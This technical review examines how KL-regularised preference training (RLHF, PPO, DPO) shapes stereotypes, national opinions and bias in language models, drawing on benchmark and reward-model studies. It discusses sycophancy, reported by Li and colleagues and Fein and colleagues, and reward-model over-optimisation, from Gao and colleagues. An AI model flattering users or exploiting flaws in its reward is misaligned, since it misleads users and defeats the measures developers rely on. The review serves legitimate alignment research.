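$$\Delta r = \frac{s^2}{\beta}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta r = s\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Halving beta doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL divergence.

A very small beta permits a large change in the model but doesn't guarantee one, and actual runs can fall far short of what the formula predicts. Raychev and colleagues cut beta by a factor of 50, which by the formula would multiply the KL divergence by 2,500. Their smoothed values rose from 0.061 to 0.887, a factor of about 15. Part of the discrepancy may come from rewards that don't follow a bell curve. But the runs also lasted only about 260 steps, and the ones with small betas probably stopped well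 before the optimum.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effects of imperfect reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller reward models. The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell, a decline called over-optimisation.

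In the experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't noticeably raise the score from the large reward model at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, it weakens the argument that the KL penalty is why stereotypes survive, because a short run with no penalty might leave the same associations in place.

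How low developers can set beta depends on the quality of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared PPO runs that used reward models of different sizes. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as beta shrank. With a 70-billion-parameter one, performance held up better, and the best result came at a smaller beta. Scores on one test, AlpacaEval, were highest at the lowest beta tried. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as its judge, and the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimising harder against them also raised the AlpacaEval score. The same could happen with a bias benchmark. If its questions resemble the examples on which the reward model learned to penalise stereotypes, a lower beta will make the model look less biased on that benchmark, regardless of how it behaves on other prompts.

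### Why a higher beta can mean more change

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that seems to contradict all of this. Raising beta in DPO made a model less toxic and less fluent, as if a stronger penalty had let it move further from the reference model.

Their method differs from ordinary DPO. They freeze the model's weights and train a "patch" of 50 vectors, which they place in front of every prompt as if they were extra words. For Llama-2-7B, the patch amounts to 0.003% of the model's parameters. They first train the patch to imitate a safer model's answers, then use DPO to train it on pairs in which the safer model's answer is always preferred and the original model's toxic answer is always rejected. The reference policy is the original, unpatched model, so if a larger beta kept the patched model closer to the reference, it would make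 the patched model's text more toxic.

Toxicity was measured by taking the highest score among several answers to each prompt and averaging these scores over prompts. Fluency was measured by perplexity, which rises as the text becomes harder for another language model to predict.

| Beta | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.24 | about 10.8 |
| 0.3 | about 0.12 | about 13.2 |
| 0.7 | slightly lower still | above 14 |

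The gradient of the DPO loss offers a possible explanation. For one prompt with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, let $\Delta$ be how far training has separated the two, compared with the reference policy:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)}$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. Its slope, which Huang and colleagues derive in full, gives the strength of the push towards further separation:

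$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Beta multiplies the push outside the sigmoid in this expression, so a larger beta speeds up training at the start. It also appears inside the sigmoid, where a larger beta makes the push fade sooner as the gap between the answers grows. The table gives the strength of the push for the three values of beta that Arif and colleagues tried.

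| Separation $\Delta$ | Beta = 0.1 | Beta = 0.3 | Beta = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.106 | 0.138 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.069 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.003 |

At the start, the push at beta 0.7 is seven times as strong as at 0.1. The two are equal at a separation of 4, and after that the push is stronger at 0.1. If the separation grows in proportion to the push, the run at 0.7 has the larger separation until both runs reach about 6, where training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer by about 400.

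The push also never reaches zero, because the same answer always wins in these toxicity pairs. The loss keeps falling as the separation grows, whatever the value of beta, so the result depends on when training stops. If judges disagreed about a pair, the opposing pushes would balance at a separation equal to the reward gap divided by beta, as in the exact solution.

Arif and colleagues used a learning rate 600 times smaller for DPO than for the imitation stage, so their runs plausibly ended early in this process. Perplexity rose as toxicity fell, which also fits a model that had moved further overall. However, the popular optimiser Adam rescales each update according to the recent size of the gradients. This cancels most of the effect of a constant multiplier, and so much of the extra early change that a larger beta would produce. We can therefore conclude from the gradient that a higher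 beta can produce more change in a short run, but not that it did so here.

Huang and colleagues used the same loss and saw beta's effect go in the usual direction. The push is equal for their smallest and largest betas, 0.05 and 0.20, at a separation of about 12. Their reported margins on training pairs peaked near 37, so at least some pairs had probably passed that separation.

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, report another reversal, which is harder to explain. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, then measured the variance in the summaries' sentiment. It was 0.210 for the SFT model. After PPO, it was 0.184 at beta 0.05, 0.121 at 0.10 and 0.073 at 0.20. DPO showed the same trend more weakly. They conclude that the KL penalty suppresses emotional language.

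But the penalty pulls the model towards the SFT model, whose summaries were the most varied, so with a large enough beta the variance would have to return to 0.210. The variance could move away from that value for a while even as the overall KL divergence shrinks, but the paper gives no KL values that would show whether this happened. The gradient argument above also can't explain the largest effect, which came from PPO, because PPO does not use the DPO loss. Until someone repeats the experiment and records the KL divergence, the result is weak evidence that the penalty itself makes models bland.

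### The missing experiment

A brief search found no study that varies beta and measures stereotypes or internal representations. Such a study would be the most direct test of whether the KL penalty preserves what a model has learned about social groups.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured racial bias after training with different methods, datasets and numbers of epochs, but did not set out to vary beta. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared social-bias scores across five post-training paths and found standard deviations of at most 0.014. This suggests that the choice of path makes little difference to these scores, but comparing whole paths can't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

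Arif and colleagues report varying beta only for toxicity, though they also had measurements suitable for a test on gender. They trained patches to reduce gender bias in text about professions, and recorded how often the model used gendered words and how unequal the probabilities of female and male pronouns were. With one patch for Llama-2-7B, the share of sentences with gendered words fell from 66% to 1%, while the pronoun gap fell only from 0.63 to 0.49. This is roughly what the style-only account predicts. Another patch, trained first on toxicity and then on gender bias, brought the share down to 3% and the gap down to 0.03, which that account does not predict. These patches all used a beta of 0.1.

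The closest evidence on representations comes from reward models. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to score answers, using an adjustable term that anchored it to the base model. Stronger anchoring kept the activations closer to those of the base model, and the changes were concentrated in the middle and final layers. Weak anchoring, which still let the activations change somewhat, gave the best results. The same measurements would work on a language model trained with a KL penalty, but a general similarity measure could miss a change in how the model represents one social group.

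A convincing experiment would use the same starting SFT model, reward model and data for every run, and include a run with no penalty. At each beta, the researchers would record the odds of stereotyped and neutral continuations, then use probes and activation patching to test whether the model still encoded the group and connected it to the stereotype. They would also need to save checkpoints throughout each run and measure the KL divergence at each one, on the training prompts and on prompts about social groups. If stereotypes persisted equally in penalised and unpenalised runs of the same length, the penalty could not be the reason they persisted.

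## Word choice and group opinions before and after alignment

Without such an experiment, much of the evidence comes from comparing models before and after post-training. Some studies check how highly the base model ranks the words an aligned model chooses. Others examine the opinions a model gives, and whether a prompt can bring back views that training has made rare. Most of these studies don't vary beta, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the KL penalty.

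### Ranking the aligned model's words

The superficial alignment hypothesis comes from *LIMA* (Chunting Zhou and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples and got a good assistant, which suggested to them that the model had learned nearly everything it needed in pretraining. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues considered this result indirect support for the hypothesis, and in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) they looked for direct evidence in the models' word choices.

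Researchers gave 1,000 instructions to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which always chose the most probable next token in its answers. At each position, they gave the base model the same instruction and the answer so far, and noted where it ranked the token that the chat model chose next.

| Base model's rank for the chat model's token | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| First | 77.7% |
| Second or third | 14.5% |
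| Fourth or lower | 7.8% |

Many tokens in the last group set the tone or structure of an answer, such as *Thank*, *However*, *Here* and the start of *Remember*. Others, such as *cannot* and *sorry*, belonged to refusals and warnings. Factual words mostly fell in the first group. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for instance, the base model's first choices included the breed's name and most of the details about its size. The two models differed most at the beginning of an answer and less as it went on. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues later found that the divergence from safety training is also concentrated in the first few tokens.

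Lin and colleagues got similar results for Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, two chat models trained with SFT alone, so the pattern doesn't depend on RLHF or its KL penalty.

The test is also weaker evidence about opinions than its percentages suggest, because the base model always predicted the next token from text the aligned model had already written. Suppose a user asks whether immigrants commit more crime, and the base model would have begun with "Yes" while the aligned model begins with "No". After "No", the base model may well predict the rest of the aligned model's answer. The test would then count one shifted token among dozens, even though the answer had reversed. Because it uses rankings, the test also misses changes in probability that don't alter the order of the candidate words.

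### Few changed words, large effects

More recent work confirms that changes can be sparse but disputes that sparse changes are superficial. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. It measured the divergence between the base model's next-token probabilities and each trained version's, which can detect shifts that a ranking misses. On competition mathematics problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for one version and more than 83% for the other.

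The second version's developers used no KL penalty, so a model can keep most of its base model's word choices without one. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions. A possible reason for such differences, according to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), is that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reward training under a strong reference constraint may only amplify what the base model already does.

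The Qwen team then tested how much the changed words mattered. They had the base model write solutions, but took the next token from the first trained version wherever the two models' probabilities diverged strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from about 8% to about 25%, the trained version's own level. Conversely, replacing about 5% of the tokens in the trained version's solutions with the base model's lowered accuracy to about 8%, though most of those substitutes looked reasonable to a human reader. These results concern mathematics, and opinions may behave differently, but they show that changing a small share of tokens can substantially change what a model does.

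*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) comes closer to testing a pure change of style by isolating the part of alignment that a base model can gain by changing only its output layer. The tokens that shifted mostly served to organise the answer. For example, starting with "To find" led the model to work step by step and reach correct answers more consistently. Reasoning tasks still required changes beyond the output layer.

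In a related argument, Lambert accepts that preference training works largely through style but rejects the description of RLHF as "just style transfer", because style and information are hard to separate and better presentation has value of its own. When asked what RLHF is, the SFT version of Tülu 3 70B wrote four plain paragraphs, while the DPO version gave similar information at greater length, with headings and numbered points. In an answer about a social group, the order of the points and the placement of a caveat can change what a reader concludes, even if every fact in it was available to the base model.

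The online edition of Lambert's RLHF Book describes post-training as drawing out potential that a base model already has. Its example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when the Allen Institute for AI changed little besides its post-training. The superficial alignment hypothesis also attributes most of a model's potential to pretraining, but the two views differ on how much work it takes to use that potential.

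Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the dispute with a definition. They measure how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given performance:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ a program that can use those weights. $C$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one with a pretrained model.

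A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. Without such a program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer critics such as Lambert by pointing out that their version doesn't require a model to reach its best possible score with little effort.

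This definition makes the hypothesis easier to defend, but less useful to someone who believes that alignment leaves opinions alone. An instruction to argue against everything the model would normally say is also a very short program, so a small amount of added information can reverse a model's opinions as easily as its tone.

### Agreement with national opinions

Survey questions test opinions more directly. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared the base models Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with four chat models built on them and three of the intermediate SFT models. Meta has not released the SFT model behind Llama 2 Chat, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF in that model.

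The researchers took 245 questions that pollsters had asked in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. For each question, they compared the model's probabilities for the answer options with the shares of people in each country who chose them. The table shows how much closer Llama 2's answers were to Americans' answers than to those of people in three other countries. A negative number means its answers were closer to those from the other country.

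| Comparison country | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| China | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Nigeria | −2.5% | 3.5% |

The other chat models moved in similar directions. Every base model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, while every aligned model agreed more with Americans. Agreement with Germany and Australia, relative to the United States, did not change significantly. The shifts are a few percentage points, and part of them might come from aligned models handling multiple-choice questions differently. Still, a change in which country's answers a model most resembles is hard to call a change in style.

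Another test of the same models suggests that SFT matters more than preference tuning, although this isn't clear from the survey results. The models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game played by speakers of American, Nigerian or Indian English. SFT raised the accuracy of one Mistral model by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Preference tuning changed the results much less.

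Ryan and colleagues also found a case where training left the base model's preferences largely unchanged. They had the Starling reward model score each of 181 countries as an answer to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with the ratings Americans gave in a 2017 Gallup poll. Yet the language model trained with this reward model ranked countries much as its base model did, and not as the reward model did. They conclude that a reward model has little influence on questions unlike those in its training prompts. This fits the mathematics, since the reward model can only score answers that the language model gives during training.

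### The stage at which opinions move

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, saving checkpoints to track the models' opinions during training. At each checkpoint, the model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

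SFT moved opinions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. When trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the same model barely changed in neutrality but became more supportive of immigration, by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration.

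The next stage usually changed less. Bhatia and colleagues applied PPO, DPO and SimPO (a method related to DPO that needs no reference policy) to two popular preference datasets. They describe the drift as minimal, but in their figures for three topics, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.01 to 0.27, and 0.27 seems too large to call minimal.

They attribute the small changes to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers differed mainly in length, tone and writing style, and rarely in position. In that case, the exact solution predicts that the odds of different opinions stay the same, whatever the strength of the penalty.

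To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of opposing answers and consistently rewarded one side. DPO now raised support for immigration by 0.53 when support was the preferred side, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when opposition was preferred. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO hardly changed opinions in either direction, which they attribute to its KL penalty. A smaller beta allowed larger shifts under PPO, so the penalty does appear to have limited the shifts here. They report the reverse for DPO, as Arif and colleagues did for toxicity. This may be because a larger beta strengthens DPO's early updates.

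These experiments partly support the strong claim, since ordinary preference data can leave a model's positions mostly where SFT put them. But SFT had already moved those positions away from the base model's, and training on clearer preferences moved them again.

### Asking for the other side

The opinions a model gives by default don't show whether it can still express others. If post-training only hides the base model's distribution, a suitable prompt should recover it. Prompting can also make a base model behave more like a chat model. Lin and colleagues showed that, with three examples and a set of general instructions, base models could match or beat some chat models. If a model could no longer adopt another view when asked, that would count against the strong claim, because training would have changed more than its default style.

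Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values. One contrast is between individual choice and duty to a group, and another is between planning a trip in detail and leaving it open. For each of six contrasts, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They held back all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

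They measured three things on the held-back questions:

- **Default:** how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt favoured neither. Dierking and colleagues call a strong concentration on one side *default collapse*.
- **Steerability:** how often it followed instructions to answer from either side. A question counted only if the model succeeded for both.
- **Recognition:** how often it could identify which answer matched each side, again counting only questions where it got both right.

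The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1. The last column shows the effect of a further round of SFT on recognition questions alone.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same general pattern under SFT, as did GPT-4.1 mini under DPO and Llama 3.1 under RLHF. Under DPO and RLHF, the losses depended on the strength of the penalty. With DPO, steerability stayed above 80% at a penalty coefficient of 2 but fell below 25% at 0.05. With RLHF, the default reached 52% at a coefficient of 0.2 and 92% at 0.001.

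RLHF can nearly eliminate a view from a model's ordinary answers even when many of the judges held it. When a quarter of the preference labels used to train the reward model favoured the minority side, the model still defaulted to the majority side 93% of the time at the weakest KL penalty, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55 to 45 split, it did so 70% of the time.

Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with American survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagreed. Llama 3.1 already gave the liberal majority's answer 82% of the time. One-sided training raised the average default to 93% and lowered steerability from 46% to 31%. Steerability started much lower than in the first experiment and fell much less.

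None of this directly compares a base model with its released chat version. GPT-4.1 mini had been post-trained before the experiment began, and the training signal was far more one-sided than usual. Dierking and colleagues cite a direct comparison by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, who found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

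### Lost knowledge or a learned habit

A defender of the strong claim can reply that training gave the models a habit of picking one kind of answer but did not erase what they had learned about the alternatives. The recognition results seem to count against this, since a model that retained this information should have been able to identify, for example, the collectivist answer. However, the recognition test used the same two-option format as the training, so a model trained to choose the individualist option every time might do so whatever the question.

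Free-text answers support the reply better. Dierking and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options, asked Llama 3.1 to argue for the side it had been trained against, and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully follows the instruction. The average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12 after SFT. The model could still usually make the opposing case in its own words, although it almost never followed both instructions in multiple-choice questions.

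The free-text results for RLHF are harder to interpret. Steerability fell with longer training at every penalty strength, and it ended lower at a coefficient of 0.1 (4.31) than at 0.001 (5.38). A stronger penalty should have kept the model closer to its starting point, but the penalty in these runs compared only the relative probabilities of the two answer options, so it did not constrain the rest of the model's output.

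The quick recovery after recognition training also suggests that the knowledge had survived. The recovery extended to work and family questions the model had never trained on, and the training left the default mostly unchanged. But in the survey experiment, the training raised steerability on the political questions to 66%, well above Llama 3.1's initial 46%, so at least some of the improvement was new rather than recovered. The recognition prompts also closely resembled the steering prompts, which could have made the recovery look more general than it was.

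The habit explanation therefore seems more likely for most of the loss, and it is consistent with the claim that training preserves what a model knows about different groups' opinions. But training has changed more than style, because a model that gives the individualist answer when told to give the collectivist one has changed in the content of its answers and in how it uses the instruction. Output tests can't show whether its activations still distinguish the two sides as clearly as before; that would take probes and activation patching.

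## Stereotype benchmarks and the reward models behind them

Stereotype benchmarks try to measure associations such as the one between surgeons and *he*, usually by comparing the probabilities of two sentences or by asking the model to choose between them. In 2022, developers ran such tests on the first large RLHF models.

### Gender bias at a lower temperature

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They had the models complete sentences such as "The Atheist man was very", using various races and religions. After RLHF, the completions tended to be more positive about every group. It was harder to tell whether the differences between groups had changed, partly because the automatic sentiment scorer made odd judgements, such as giving a score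 near zero to a text about an atheist who based his ethics on reason and observation.

Their first gender test used sentences such as "The CEO was a". The RLHF models were more than ten times less likely than the others to continue with a gendered word such as *father*, which left too little to measure. The researchers therefore reversed the order, to "For work, the lady is a", and compared the probabilities of 76 occupations across 12 pairs of words such as *lady* and *gentleman*. The bias score for an occupation $O$ is

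$$B_O = \frac{1}{12} \sum_{(g_f,\, g_m)} \log \frac{P(O \mid g_f)}{P(O \mid g_m)}$$

where $g_f$ and $g_m$ are the female and male words in a pair. The overall score is the average size of $B_O$, ignoring its sign.

Occupations that leaned female or male in the model before RLHF leaned the same way afterwards, but more strongly. The leanings before and after RLHF were very strongly correlated. The RLHF models closely resembled the pre-RLHF model sampled at a temperature of about 0.6.

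Temperature sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. At temperature $T$, the probability of each word becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$, which divides the log-odds between any two words by $T$. If a model gives *she* 80% and *he* 20% at temperature 1, *she* gets 91% at temperature 0.6. The bias score is built from log probabilities, so it also grows by a factor of roughly $1/T$. RLHF usually concentrates a model's probabilities on fewer answers, so it can raise the score without creating any new association between gender and work.

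The exact solution predicts this sharpening only under certain rewards, since equal rewards would leave the odds at 80 to 20. Suppose instead that the reward model tends to give higher scores to answers that were already more probable, so that $r(y) = c \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for some positive number $c$. The optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

which is the reference policy at temperature $\beta/(\beta + c)$. Chance drift during training could also contribute, as in the runs of GX-Chen and colleagues that ended up printing a single number.

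The KL penalty probably didn't preserve the old pattern. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues thought it might be wholly unnecessary. Their reward model is a better explanation. When they gave it sentences such as "The CEO was a lady", its scores varied at least as much between words for the same gender as between matching male and female words. This comparison could have missed a small but consistent preference, but it provides no evidence that training discouraged the stereotypes.

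OpenAI tested InstructGPT on two sets of paired sentences. Winogender pairs differ only in a pronoun, as when a mechanic tells a customer that *he* or *she* has finished a repair. CrowS-Pairs sentences differ in the group they imply, for example through the names Carl and Jerome. The score was the entropy of the model's choice, which is 1 bit when both sentences are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain of one. These are the scores for the largest models, with no added instruction:

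| Model | Winogender | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.735 | 0.410 |
| SFT | 0.503 | 0.241 |
| PPO | 0.618 | 0.326 |
| PPO with pretraining text mixed in | 0.737 | 0.413 |

The SFT model's choices were much more certain than GPT-3's, and the PPO model's were somewhat more certain. When PPO also included training on pretraining text, the resulting model's choices were almost exactly as certain as GPT-3's, so RLHF had not reduced bias on this measure.

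However, entropy doesn't measure which option a model prefers. A model that moves from 80% *she* to 91% *she* gets the same score as one that moves to 91% *he*. When OpenAI's researchers instructed the last model in the table to be respectful and unbiased, its CrowS-Pairs score fell to 0.243, which counts as more bias. The model may have become more certain of the inoffensive sentence, but the researchers found no clear pattern in which sentences it preferred.

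Toxicity also depended heavily on the instructions. With no instructions, InstructGPT's text was about as toxic as GPT-3's. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. Training had evidently left it able to produce toxic text and made it better at following instructions to do so.

### Agreement with stereotypes

Unlike these early tests, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) followed the same models through every stage of training on public data. It used Llama 7B and three models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The data were about 100,000 comparisons Anthropic had collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. After SFT on the chosen answers, the researchers trained one copy of each model with PPO (beta 0.05) and another with DPO (beta 0.1).

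In the stereotype test, each model was asked whether it agreed with 1,152 statements covering 24 groups and 16 topics. One was that Black people are drug addicts. The bias score is the share of statements to which the model answered "Yes". It rose from below 0.4 in the base models to above 0.8 after PPO or DPO, and most of the increase came from SFT.

Toxicity hardly changed. Li and colleagues had each model continue about 1,200 sentences that tend to provoke toxic text and recorded the most toxic of five attempts. The scores rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO or DPO. They attribute this to the preference data, in which 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones were highly toxic. SFT imitates the chosen answers, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

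The models' tone stayed the same while their agreement with stereotypes more than doubled, which seems to be the reverse of what the style-only account predicts. But the models may only have become more likely to agree with anything. Li and colleagues suggest the cause is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which training for helpfulness can encourage.

Another of their tests supports a simpler version of this explanation. They described 983 immoral acts and asked the models whether each was wrong. The correct answer was always "Yes", and the share of "No" answers fell from 57% to about 40%. A growing tendency to answer "Yes" would make a model look more ethical on this test and more prejudiced on the other. The researchers would have needed statements that contradict the stereotypes to distinguish this tendency from prejudice. If a model agrees both that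 a group is lazy and that it is hard-working, its answers show little about what it associates with the group.

The scoring may also exaggerate the change because it records only the model's most probable answer. If the probability of "Yes" rose from 45% to 55% on every statement, the bias score would rise from 0 to 1.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that sycophancy persists in five reward models, including several of the best available. Removing a single direction from a reward model's activations reduced some other faults, such as a preference for longer or shorter answers, but didn't work for sycophancy. Reward models can't explain most of the increase that Li and colleagues observed, though, because it happened during SFT, which doesn't use one.

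### Stigma against transgender and nonbinary people

Ovalle, Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, looked at groups that common benchmarks mostly leave out. They found that the bias tests published by developers of 15 leading families of chat models treated gender mainly as male or female. Their own test used 90,000 prompts such as "Alex is genderfluid" and "Alex came out as genderfluid". The models continued the text, and a classifier judged whether the continuation showed negative regard for the person.

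The study compared Pythia and Llama models at several stages of training. DPO started from the base model in some runs and from the SFT model in others, and the starting model was also the reference policy. Beta was 0.1 in every DPO run. The table shows the percentage of continuations about transgender and nonbinary people that were negative, minus the same percentage for men and women in general.

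| Model | Base | SFT | DPO from base | DPO from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

When applied to the base model, DPO narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in Llama 7B and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. When applied to the SFT model, it left a gap at least as large as the base model's in every case, and in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B the gap was clearly wider than after SFT alone. A penalty that only kept the models close to their reference policies would not have widened the gap.

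Part of the increase reflects a shift in subject towards hardship. For a prompt about a person living proudly as bigender, the base version of Llama 13B continued with a neutral remark about transitioning. After DPO, the model wrote that the person was living a lie and feared being fired. The classifier labels both contempt and accounts of discrimination as negative, so the gap does not measure prejudice alone. But a tendency to turn mentions of nonbinary people into stories of hardship is still a change in content.

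Ovalle and colleagues also examined the reward that DPO implies. Rearranging the exact solution gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so comparing the log-ratios of two answers shows which one training favoured. The researchers took 15,600 pairs of insulting sentences that differed only in the group they insulted, such as a claim that transgender people are unfit for professional work and the same claim about people of a binary gender. They recorded how often the version about transgender or nonbinary people had the higher implied reward.

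| Model | DPO from base | DPO from SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 58% | 51% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 72% | 61% |
| Llama 7B | 83% | 78% |
| Llama 13B | 74% | 92% |

If DPO had changed the relative probabilities of these sentences only by random noise, the figures would all be near 50%, but most are far higher. The insults about transgender people may still have become less probable, because training could have lowered the probability of both versions and lowered the other version's more. The test also included no favourable sentences, so it can't rule out that DPO raised the relative probability of the word *transgender* in any sentence, which would produce high figures without any link to stigma.

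In the Llama models, DPO tended slightly to favour the same insults as the reference policy, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.21. In the Pythia models, the correlations were close to zero or negative. The implied reward measures movement away from the reference policy, so a positive correlation suggests that training slightly widened existing differences. Ovalle and colleagues instead take the Llama result as a sign that pretrained biases persist beneath adjusted outputs, in line with the superficial alignment hypothesis. But if DPO had simply preserved those biases, there would have been no movement to correlate with them.

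### The stereotypes that reward models favour

DPO's implied reward comes from the trained model itself, but researchers can test a separate reward model for stereotypes before it trains anything.

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models, mostly in the third quarter of 2024. One test, StereoSet, introduces someone, such as a Hispanic professor, and offers three continuations: one stereotyped (he came here illegally), one anti-stereotyped (he is a legal citizen) and one irrelevant (the knee was bruised). Two of the models, UltraRM and LLM-Blender, tended to score the stereotyped continuation highest. Three others ranked each continuation first about equally often, so they may not have been capable enough for their results to mean much. Adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt did not reliably help.

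A reward model's ranking of two answers determines which one becomes more likely relative to the other, but the size of the reward gap also affects the resulting language model. Yang's claim that two reward models with the same ranking will produce the same language model is therefore too strong.

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) ran StereoSet on 27 newer and older models and studied five highly rated ones in detail. They compared the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences directly. The results for Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model, show that an average can be misleading.

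| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotyped sentence scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite tendencies cancel out. All five models favoured the stereotyped sentence for gender, and four did for profession. All five favoured the anti-stereotyped sentence for religion, but there were so few pairs that the result was statistically clear for only one model. Four models favoured the anti-stereotyped sentence for race, and the fifth was neutral.

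In the larger group, 12 of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes, and none significantly favoured the reverse. On race, seven leaned towards stereotypes and seven leaned against them. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and work.

In the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective, a stereotype's odds would stay the same if the reward model scored the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped endings equally. Otherwise, the odds shift towards the higher-scoring ending, and the KL penalty affects only how far. If the reference policy gives the stereotyped ending a 60% probability and the anti-stereotyped ending 40%, and beta is 0.1, then scoring the anti-stereotyped ending 0.1 points higher lowers the stereotyped ending's probability to 36%. Scoring the stereotyped ending 0.1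 points higher raises it to 80%.

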